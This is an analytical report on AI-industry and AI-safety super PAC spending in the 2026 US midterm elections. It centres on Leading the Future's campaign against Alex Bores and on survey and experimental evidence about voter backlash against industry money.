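Hiding the source of the money from voters doesn't necessarily weaken the threat, because politicians and their consultants usually find out who paid. But as the New Jersey race shows, spending against one candidate in a primary with several can help another whom the spender likes even less.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

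Public opinion on AI resembles the Israel case more than the crypto case. Few voters chose a candidate because of stablecoins, so Fairshake could attack candidates over other subjects with little risk. Many voters distrust AI, as Democratic voters came to distrust AIPAC, but how much they care is less clear. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that pre-election polls showed a wary public that didn't rank AI high among its concerns. *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (Ynet, 2026), drawing on Politico, reports that 56 percent of voters in exit polls called AI and data centers a decisive or major factor. The exit poll figure includes voters angry about a data center near their homes, who may have no opinion on safety rules for AI developers.

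AI companies also face organised opponents, just as the crypto industry faced the banks. Ynet describes an alliance of technology policy veterans, consumer advocates, antitrust groups and AI engineers. Unlike the banks, the alliance can't rely on a respected business owner in nearly every district to call a legislator. Local opposition to data centers may be the closest equivalent.

AI differs most from both precedents in how much money the opposing side spends. Ynet puts 2026 spending by groups that favor regulation at $44.4 million, against $27.9 million by the industry's side. Porter, Brown, Bowman and Bush had donors, but none had the support of a network similar in size to the attacker's and devoted to defending its critics. A legislator who reads about Porter should therefore expect a smaller net loss than hers from supporting an AI bill, provided the groups that favor regulation are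 willing to spend on him.

The crypto industry's failure in September 2026 offers AI safety advocates only limited reassurance. The industry needed 60 senators to pass its bill, so opponents needed only 41 to block it. AI companies are in the same position when they ask Congress to preempt state AI laws. In the states, however, the companies mostly want to stop bills, so advocates have to assemble a majority.

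## The 2026 congressional races: the campaign against Alex Bores and the wider record

Leading the Future spent more on defeating Alex Bores than on any other congressional race of 2026. He lost by four or five percentage points, and observers still disagree about whether the attack hurt or helped him. In other races the group mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway, so its many wins are weak evidence of its power.

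### From the announcement to the vote

Bores entered the race in October 2025 to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, which runs through Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. When Leading the Future announced its campaign against him in November, his odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi were 10 percent, while those of Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, were 61 percent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Lasher had worked for Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and all three endorsed him.

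The first advertisement against Bores, in December, was about AI policy. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the argument of Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". In January, Think Big turned to his work history. City & State (2026) reported that month that Bores had spent nearly five years at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. A new advertisement accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE".

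Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of its immigration work. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that his campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter and that the group did not back down. Think Big had spent nearly $120,000 on the advertisement about AI and $326,000 on the one about Palantir. Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the Republican arm, not to Think Big.

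Before the advertisements against him appeared, Bores predicted in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico Magazine profile, that they would have little to do with policy. An industry that wants to punish the sponsor of a popular safety law doesn't have to turn voters against the law if it can find something else they dislike about the sponsor.

Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent its first $450,000 supporting Bores in February, after Think Big had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In March both networks gave polls to Transformer, which published them in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. The other leading candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former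 Republican known for attacking President Trump.

| Poll paid for by | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |

A poll for Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11 percent, with Schlossberg leading at 25. None of the three polls had a neutral sponsor, and their results differ too much to show what effect the first $2.55 million of AI spending had. Prediction markets had Lasher comfortably ahead throughout this period.

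The race then narrowed to Lasher and Bores. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had Bores ahead. The day before the primary, Kalshi gave Bores a 31 percent chance and Lasher 68 percent. On 23 June, Lasher won with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. Our Town Downtown gives Schlossberg 10.8 percent and Conway 6.1, behind a health care activist, Nina Schwalbe.

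### Who paid for what

Nearly all the outside money in the race came from five sources.

| Source | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | about $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (the crypto executive Chris Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and people with links to the AI safety movement) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
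| A super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | at least $10 million |

Super PACs spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, by Transformer's count. Employees of AI companies also gave over $450,000 directly to his campaign.

News reports give very different totals for the race because they count different groups. The Verge (2026) puts the technology industry's spending at $27.83 million, which covers both sides of the AI dispute but leaves out Bloomberg. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million because it counts only Leading the Future and Public First. Gothamist reports more than $39 million from all outside interests. The Verge's figure plus Bloomberg's $10 million is about $38 million, so other groups must have spent only a little over $1 million.

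How much Public First spent is less certain. Most reports from June give about $13 million, which is also roughly what remains of Sledge's total after subtracting Think Big's $8.1 million. A November Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV Profit, gives $15 million. Bloomberg got Public First's overall total from the group itself, so the higher figure may include spending that the network did not report as independent expenditures. By either figure, AI money in this race favored Bores by more than two to one.

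That advantage came late. An earlier count in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.17 million spent against Bores and $5.5 million spent for him. By the primary, Think Big's spending had roughly doubled, while spending in support of Bores had more than tripled.

### Why Bores lost

The industry can reasonably claim that Bores was roughly level in May and had lost by late June, while it spent another $4 million against him. But anyone who says the attack decided the race has to explain why $8 million spent against Bores had more effect than $19 million spent for him. Perhaps the early advertisements led voters to associate him with Palantir before anyone paid for a response.

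The money spent supporting Bores may also have hurt him. Fortune (2026) reported that in a debate in early June, Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the technology donors backing him. Leading the Future criticised him for the same support in its advertisements. A candidate running against the influence of AI companies is in an awkward position when the largest group helping him has Anthropic's backing, even though Anthropic says its gifts can't pay for election work. Counter-spending of this kind doesn't simply cancel an attack dollar for dollar, contrary to the iceberg model's assumption.

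Others think the attack made Bores well known. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tougher technology laws, predicted on the day of the announcement (2025) that the attack would strengthen his reputation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates AI safety rules, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He claims in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

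The rise in Bores's betting odds from 10 to 31 percent seems to support Calvin, but some of it would have happened anyway, because the other candidates' combined odds fell from 29 percent in November to about 1 percent by the eve of the primary. If that lost share had gone to Lasher and Bores in proportion to their November odds, Bores would have reached about 14 percent. The rest of the rise could have come from the publicity, the $19 million, his own campaigning, or Schlossberg's failure to hold on to an early lead.

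Voters may have sympathized with Bores after the attack, and donors certainly gave money. Transformer attributes part of the $19 million to a backlash against Leading the Future. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a Public First spokesperson said the network was there so that candidates who champion AI guardrails wouldn't "have to stand alone". The attack may have lost Bores votes directly but left him better off overall because of the money and attention it brought him. A state legislator who can't attract rival donors would get only whatever sympathy voters felt.

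Lasher probably won because he was stronger from the start. He was the retiring member's chosen successor and had the governor's support, and Bloomberg spent more on his behalf than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Outside spending, including Bloomberg's, came to about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher and $19 million in Bores's favor. With spending almost even, the party establishment's preferred candidate won by a few points. Leading the Future could still have made the difference, because a swing of two and a half points would have changed the winner, but the favorite's victory is weak evidence that it did.

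Leading the Future didn't claim credit for the result. Vlasto responded with a general statement about supporting a national framework for AI. Calvin took this to mean that the group knew it hadn't caused the defeat, although a group with an unpopular cause might also prefer not to celebrate in public.

### What another legislator could learn from the race

Leading the Future spent $8 million on the race, but the seat went to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He also supported a national moratorium on building data centers, and on election night he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take direction from either of them.

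This is fairly reassuring for a legislator deciding whether to support an AI bill. Leading the Future attacked the bill's lead author and left a cosponsor, Lasher, alone, even though both were running for the same seat. This is close to the model in which an opponent always punishes the sponsor and other supporters have little to fear. It doesn't establish that cosponsors are safe in general, because the group may have thought Lasher was unlikely to win. Its own March poll had him at 6 percent.

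A legislator considering whether to lead an AI bill could find the race much less reassuring. In Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says the industry is warning that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without its input will become a target. He thinks Public First was telling such people that they can count on its support. White similarly told NPR the day before the primary that the spending was largely about warning other candidates, since one junior member of Congress would have had little effect on AI law.

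Bores had argued that a victory would show other leaders that they could withstand the industry's money. In the same article he claimed that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. His defeat meant advocates could not point to a simple success, but 35 percent in a crowded field was a respectable result. By November he was telling Politico that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). He had a stake in what he said both times, and the national mood had moved a long way toward his party between the two statements.

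Three other legislators who wrote AI bills won their races. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, both won seats in the US House with help from Public First. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah State Senate while openly criticising AI super PACs.

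Leading the Future does not seem to have repeated the attack. Transformer reported just after the June primary that Bores was the only candidate the group had opposed, and Bloomberg's review of its final record in November names no other. These reports are not quite proof, and the group can harm a candidate without officially opposing anyone, by paying for ads that praise a rival. But one direct attack in more than a year is far fewer than people expected after the launch announcement.

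The campaign may have cost Leading the Future more than the $8 million it spent. The $25 million donation that Brockman withdrew would have been his second of the year, and Bloomberg reports that he backed out amid pushback from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. If the race was the reason, the group lost about three times as much in donations as it had spent on the attack. Ron Conway, whom Bloomberg describes as the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he wouldn't give again. Models of threats usually count only the money spent on a campaign as the cost of punishing someone, but Leading the Future also has to consider how its donors and their employees will react.

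A future sponsor can't rely on a defense as large as the one Bores had. In July, Public First's cofounder Brad Carson said the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article reprinted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But Bloomberg counts only 17 congressional candidates the group had backed by the end. Kovacevich said it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon".

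### Where the rest of the money went

Estimates of the national total also depend on what they include. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker, which puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Bloomberg gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, which supplied its own figure, together more than $117 million. The larger total may include issue advertisements, transfers to other committees and spending on state races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The $79 million figure is therefore safer for congressional races.

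Leading the Future spent much less than its announcements suggested. The group said it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. But Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the federal filings of the super PAC and its affiliated groups. In March the group planned to spend $125 million on the midterms, but it ended them with just over $20 million in the bank, enough for about two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. A legislator who judges the threat by the announced figures will therefore overestimate how many people the group can attack at once.

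Most of the money went into primaries. Together the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, by Sledge's count, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, attributes $27.38 million of that to Leading the Future. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October while holding $34 million in cash.

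Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks held back because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. TechCrunch gives the more practical reason that Leading the Future thought money worked better in primaries, where it can make little-known candidates familiar and shape their approach to AI. Both are probably true. In a district that always elects the same party, a few hundred thousand dollars in an open primary can help choose someone who then stays in Congress for many years.

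In Texas, for example, American Mission, the network's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who was running for an open seat. The advertisement did not mention AI directly and referred only to his support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. Jessica Steinmann also won the nomination in another Texas district, with $500,000 from Leading the Future, though she had Trump's endorsement as well. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) noted that both districts were safely Republican.

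The table lists some of the larger or more informative campaign expenditures outside New York. The figures come mainly from UA.News, Common Dreams, Stan, and Miller and colleagues.

| Candidate | Race | AI money in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million, Leading the Future and a linked group | Lost in November |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd District | $1.4 million, Leading the Future | Lost primary |
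| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th District | over $1.1 million, Leading the Future | Won primary |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st District | about $590,000, Leading the Future | Lost in November |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st District | over $500,000, Leading the Future | Won primary, lost in November |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th District | over $300,000, Leading the Future | Won in November |
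| Scott Wiener (D) | California, House | $3 million, transferred by Public First to a supporting committee | Won in November |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina, House | over $1.6 million, Public First | Won primary and general election |

Graham's defeat was one of the biggest surprises of the election, since Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. In September, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states including South Carolina, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Dakota, where Republicans normally win easily. Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the group, joined in during the last weeks. Graham still lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Reported totals for the spending in support of Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million, because some cover only American Mission and others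 include Building the Future.

The national swing toward Democrats explains some of these results. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans either AI network backed in the closest races lost. Graham might have lost by more without the money. The same swing helped Rutinel and many other Democrats who supported AI regulation, so their victories don't show that voters chose them for supporting it.

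Jimmy Gomez's loss is harder to attribute to the swing. Gomez, a California Democrat supported by Leading the Future, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres after Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 in her favor and more on advertisements against him. Politicians can now become targets for accepting the AI industry's help as well as for opposing the industry. Because there is only one such case, nobody can say how much the spending contributed.

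### Why win rates reveal so little

By Bloomberg's count in early November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won (85 percent), with two races still uncalled. Ten of the 17 Public First backed had won (59 percent). The gap mostly reflects which races each group entered, rather than a difference in power.

Suppose a group backs 48 candidates, of whom 40 are in safe seats with a 97 percent chance of winning and eight have even odds. If its money has no effect, it can expect about 43 winners, or 89 percent. If the money is quite effective and raises each of the eight candidates' chances by 10 percentage points, the group can expect only 0.8 more winners, for a win rate of 91 percent. Luck alone would often change the total by two in either direction, so the win rate wouldn't show whether the money had worked. A second group that backs five safe candidates and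 twelve with even odds would expect about 11 winners out of 17, even if its money had no effect.

White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which she also found in Fairshake's giving. Her tracker separates competitive races, which the Cook Political Report rates as toss-ups or as leaning to one party, from those with a likely winner. It also records whether the industry's goal was "achieved", which Citation Needed's *Elections* defines as the preferred outcome occurring, whether or not the spending caused it.

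White's *Election results* combines crypto and AI money in its election-night data on earlier primaries. The industries got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money went to the winning side. They lost more often where they spent heavily, probably because those races were in doubt.

Primaries for open seats are more informative than the reelection of a safe incumbent because they are competitive. But even in those primaries, other groups usually supported Leading the Future's candidates too. Bean, for example, also had help from crypto and pro-Israel groups. A fair test would compare Leading the Future's candidates with similar candidates who had the same odds before it spent money, but nobody has published that comparison for 2026.

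Leading the Future's win rate may still influence legislators. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries, and the group publicised its early victories as evidence that its candidates would deliver results. A state legislator who hears only that figure could easily conclude that the group decides elections. Advocates can reduce that fear with little effort by telling legislators how many of those candidates were already favorites.

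Electing a candidate does not guarantee his or her support either. Donalds, the new governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose, although the group had spent at least $2 million on advertisements for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails to make sure AI development "happens carefully and transparently".

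Members who won safe seats may still listen to Leading the Future when Congress writes a bill. After the election its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Bloomberg that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. An opponent needs 41 votes to block such a bill and can look for them among members of both parties who were never at risk of losing their seats.

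## Surveys and experiments on backlash against industry money

One race can't show whether an attack by the AI industry wins votes for its target. Alex Bores's odds rose after Leading the Future announced its campaign against him, but other candidates were fading and his allies were spending heavily in the same months. Opinion polls from 2026 and experiments with political advertising give a better idea of how backlash works, because each tests one part of it.

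For an attack to produce backlash among voters, four things have to happen:

1. Voters learn who paid for the advertisements.
2. They dislike the payer.
3. They connect the attack to something the target did that they approve of, such as sponsoring a safety law.
4. They care enough about it to change their vote.

Some voters drop out at each step, so the shares multiply. Let $a$, $d$, $c$ and $w$ be the shares who get through each step, counting only those who got through the one before. Let $p$ be the share of voters whom the advertisements turn against the target. The target's net gain is then

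$$G = a\,d\,c\,w - p$$

Suppose 30 percent of voters learn who paid for the attack advertisements, two-thirds of them dislike the funder, half of those connect the attack to a law they support, and one in five of the voters who make that connection change their vote. Backlash then moves 2 percent of the electorate. If the advertisements turn 3 percent against the targeted legislator, he still loses more votes than he gains.

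### Learning who paid

Few Americans had heard of Leading the Future, the main AI super PAC, during the primaries. In a Politico poll of 2,035 adults in April 2026, 9 percent knew of it and 3 percent knew of Fairshake, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Manhattan Democrats probably knew more about Leading the Future because they had received months of its messages about Bores, but voters in most districts had little reason to learn the name.

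Campaign advertisements must say who paid for them, but names like Think Big and American Mission don't reveal much. Lesenyie ran randomized experiments on different states' disclosure rules and found that in most cases an advertisement with the standard federal disclaimer worked no differently from one with no disclaimer.

Telling viewers who the donors are can make more difference. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky used a real advertisement from the 2010 Missouri Senate race, in which the super PAC American Crossroads attacked the Democrat Robin Carnahan. After 1,213 people watched it, some saw a list of the group's top five donors and others read news articles about the group, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013).

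In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) put the information in the advertisement itself. They recruited 2,020 people online, who read about a fictional state senate race and watched a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent, Mike Erickson. The versions of the ad differed only in the closing line.

| What viewers learned | Experiment | Effect on the attack |
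|---|---|---|
| Top five donors and amounts, in a plain list | Missouri | Weaker |
| Top donors, in a news article | Missouri | No apparent change |
| That the group kept its donors secret, in a news article | Missouri | Weaker, and by more than with the list |
| Top donors and amounts, in the closing line | Fictional race | Somewhat weaker, but not significantly different from no closing line |
| That the group doesn't disclose its donors, in the closing line | Fictional race | No clear change |
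| The group's name only, in the closing line | Fictional race | No clear change |

In the fictional race, participants discounted the attack on Erickson when they saw the donors' names, but it still hurt him. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale regardless of the closing line, and only 16 percent of participants said they would vote for him.

The two experiments had different results on secrecy. Dowling and colleagues suggest that one line about undisclosed donors may be too subtle for most viewers, whereas a news article can explain why the secrecy matters. That would affect nonprofits such as Build American AI, which can run policy advertisements without naming donors. Dowling and colleagues also cite a count from the 2014 state elections, in which nonprofits that hid their donors got the result they wanted in 63 percent of races, compared with just under half for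 all independent groups. Those nonprofits may just have picked easier races.

Experiments with fictional donors may understate the backlash against a company like OpenAI, which some voters already resent, because participants had no reason to resent "Telanova Technologies". But the experiments may also overstate backlash because they showed participants the donors' names, and in a real campaign somebody has to pay to tell voters who the donors are.

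### Who gets the blame

Candidates who run attack advertisements themselves take a risk. *What the research shows*, a review by the Polarization Research Lab, concludes that negative campaigning does little to keep an opponent's voters at home and rarely benefits the attacker. An outside group can take that risk on a candidate's behalf. *Attacks without consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three experiments in which people saw the same advertisement with only the sponsor changed. Candidates did better when a party attacked their opponent than when they did it themselves, and better still when a group did. This is most likely because many voters don't connect a candidate with a group's advertisements. In a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, Dowling and Wichowsky warn that greater disclosure "may not completely offset the group advantage".

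Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, also found that attacks from unknown groups worked better than attacks from candidates. Disclosing the donors made the two equally effective. But after disclosure, groups funded by small donors did no better than groups funded by large ones. Voters may be discounting any message backed by an organised interest, rich or not.

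Leading the Future is never on the ballot, so a voter who resents it can only punish it by voting for the candidate it opposes. In Manhattan, that candidate's main rival, Micah Lasher, had cosponsored the RAISE Act, so a Democrat angry at the AI industry could comfortably vote for either man.

Anger at an attack can also help a candidate who had no part in it. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, by Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, reports a large field experiment during an Italian mayoral election and a survey experiment about a fictitious one. When one candidate attacked another, the third main candidate gained. The attacker was a candidate, so the result may not apply to super PACs. Still, a target in a crowded primary has some reason to worry that the sympathy vote will go to another candidate.

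### What voters thought of AI in 2026

In the NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the month before found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans held this view. Half of those polled also thought AI was good for them personally. In a Cook Political Report poll, voters in 37 swing districts viewed AI companies unfavorably by two to one, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. A legislator attacked with the industry's money therefore doesn't have to persuade many voters to dislike the companies paying for the attacks.

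It is less certain how many people vote on that dislike. The 56 percent in the exit poll combines 23 percent who called AI and data centers a "crucial" factor and 33 percent who called them a "major" one. But a voter can call many factors major, and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions a pre-election poll of Wisconsin voters that also ranked data centers below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

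Party loyalty limits backlash in a general election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in the network's exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Party loyalty doesn't restrain voters in a primary, since all the candidates belong to one party. That leaves more room for backlash in primaries, where Leading the Future has spent most of its money.

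In October 2026, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action asked more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio directly about AI money in elections. About 85 percent were concerned about AI companies and executives spending to influence the midterms, and 72 percent were concerned about spending by AIPAC. Roughly three-quarters of respondents, and about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate with funding from AI super PACs, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026).

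These figures probably exaggerate the effect on votes. Guardrails Action campaigns for strong AI rules, and its director also founded the Guardrails Alliance super PAC. The question told people where the money came from, but only 9 percent of Americans had heard of Leading the Future in April. Real voters have to find out the source themselves, then weigh it against everything else about the candidates. The question was about candidates whom AI money supports, so the answers don't directly measure sympathy for candidates it attacks.

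### Opposition to data centers and support for safety laws

Much of the anger at AI in 2026 was about data centers. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that restricted them. The researchers who wrote the article had surveyed 1,000 adults that August, and 65 percent opposed a data center in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, the reason closest to the purpose of a safety law.

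The two attitudes overlap. CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are also the ones who oppose local data centers, and a data center may be the only part of the AI industry a voter can see. But a candidate can promise to stop a data center without supporting any rules for the companies that train the models. Because Lasher wanted a national moratorium on building data centers, he could appeal to these voters without having been the lead author of a safety law.

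Voters do like the idea of regulating AI. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 80 percent of Americans, including 79 percent of Republicans, favor a federal agency to oversee it. Large majorities in both parties also want treaties that regulate large-scale AI programs. But the domestic tests and audits in the survey apply to programs that decide insurance claims, loans or job applications, and have little in common with the RAISE Act's rules on catastrophic risk.

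Answers about catastrophic risk depend on the wording. In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI (40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans). In the Guardrails Action poll, about three in five agreed with the much weaker claim that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival.

In December 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters a question that was closer to a vote on AI law. Sixty-one percent of Democratic voters and 68 percent of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who voted to block state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). About 15 percent of each group said they would be more likely to. Demand Progress opposes bills that block state AI laws, and its question has the same weakness as other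 "less likely" questions. Still, the result suggests that a sponsor's position is popular with Democratic primary voters, if they hear about it.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that Leading the Future planned to follow the crypto industry's example and advertise on whatever issues voters already cared about, even if its advertisements never mentioned AI. In Texas, the group called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In Manhattan, it sent mailings and text messages urging Democrats to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE".

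With this method the group could appeal to Trump's supporters in one state and his opponents in another. It also separates the attack from the safety law. A voter may know that AI investors paid for the mailing, dislike them, and still hold Bores's years at Palantir against him. For backlash to work, the target has to persuade that voter that the attack is really about AI while also answering an accusation about immigration.

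Other legislators usually find out who is paying for a campaign even when the industry doesn't publicize its role, so the industry can frighten them without giving voters much reason to object. Leading the Future gave up some of this advantage in New York by publicly announcing its campaign against Bores and giving AI policy as the reason. Bores said in February that this openness had been "nothing but a benefit so far", but a future attacker could be less open.

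### Making the money an issue

Targets and their allies try to supply the information that the advertisements leave out. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat who favors AI regulation, told Politico that his party should make the industry's spending an issue in itself. Demand Progress launched a website, AI Money Watch, that uses federal filings to show which candidates Leading the Future supports and opposes (Common Dreams, *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*, 2026). Such a website mainly reaches journalists and people who already care about the issue.

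Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign in Ohio reached many more people. According to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), the campaign drew attention to Jon Husted's tech donors, ran advertisements calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio", and put up billboards directing voters to a website about his role in bringing the centers there. A memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centers the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Brown had an advantage over most targets of industry spending because he was a famous former senator with enough money to choose which issue to argue about. He also chose data centers rather than cryptocurrency, although the crypto industry was spending the most against him.

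Backlash can be easier to produce among donors than among voters. A fundraising appeal goes to people anywhere in the country who already follow AI policy and know what Leading the Future is, so most of the steps toward backlash are complete before they open the message. Two thousand such people giving $500 each would raise $1 million, while two thousand extra votes would decide only a very close congressional primary. By February, Anthropic employees alone had given Bores $168,500. A targeted candidate can use this money to tell voters who is behind an attack, but he has to become known among those donors before he can raise it.

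*Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by QuitGPT, the organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, asks politicians to pledge to reject support from the industry-funded Leading the Future. More than 50 groups joined the campaign, including the climate group Sunrise and the progressive network Indivisible. Signatories include Senator Ed Markey, Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, and Angela Gonzales-Torres, a candidate for the House in California.

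A candidate can't refuse an independent expenditure, since the super PAC spends the money without asking. Candidates who sign the pledge can only disown it. Markey and Casar had little to lose by signing, because both are outspoken critics of the industry and Leading the Future was unlikely to help them. The pledge does more when it makes undecided candidates wary of the group's support. Jeff Hauser, who runs an organisation that opposes corporate influence in politics, told MarketWatch in October that candidates no longer wanted that support, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026). If he is right, Leading the Future has less to offer the candidates it favours. It can still attack a candidate it opposes, and that candidate's rival can benefit without breaking the pledge.

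### When the defenders also have AI money

AI money also paid for much of Bores's defense, and the Guardrails Action poll suggests why Lasher's criticism of that money could hurt Bores. The poll question covered super PACs backed by "AI companies or their executives". That description fits Leading the Future, but many voters would also apply it to Public First, whose donors include Anthropic and its chief executive. If three-quarters of voters do hold AI money against a candidate, they could hold it against Bores as easily as against anyone Leading the Future supports.

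Defenders can answer that Public First's donors are asking for rules that would bind their own companies, while Leading the Future's donors want fewer state rules. The distinction is reasonable, and QuitGPT's pledge allows for it by covering only Leading the Future. But this defense takes longer to explain than the accusation, and it doesn't satisfy everyone who favors regulation. Voters of Tomorrow, a youth group that endorsed the pledge, complains about "proxy wars between AI companies".

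A candidate can win despite the association. Valerie Foushee narrowly won her North Carolina primary with Public First's help, but she was an incumbent and wasn't asking voters to protect her from the AI industry. This kind of help does more harm to a targeted candidate whose main argument is that AI billionaires want to silence him. He would do better with money from unions, parents' groups or small donors, if he could raise enough. Otherwise he has to decide whether the extra advertising is worth a weaker argument, and in a race where the industry spends $8 million, he will usually need the advertising.

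### Whether a little-known legislator could count on backlash

An attack is most likely to help its target when voters already know and dislike its funder, news coverage ties the attack to a popular law, and the target's rival sides with the industry. It also helps if the target doesn't rely on AI money. The attacks on Bores drew publicity, but his main rival supported the same law and his defenders came largely from the AI world. He lost narrowly, so backlash may have offset part of the damage.

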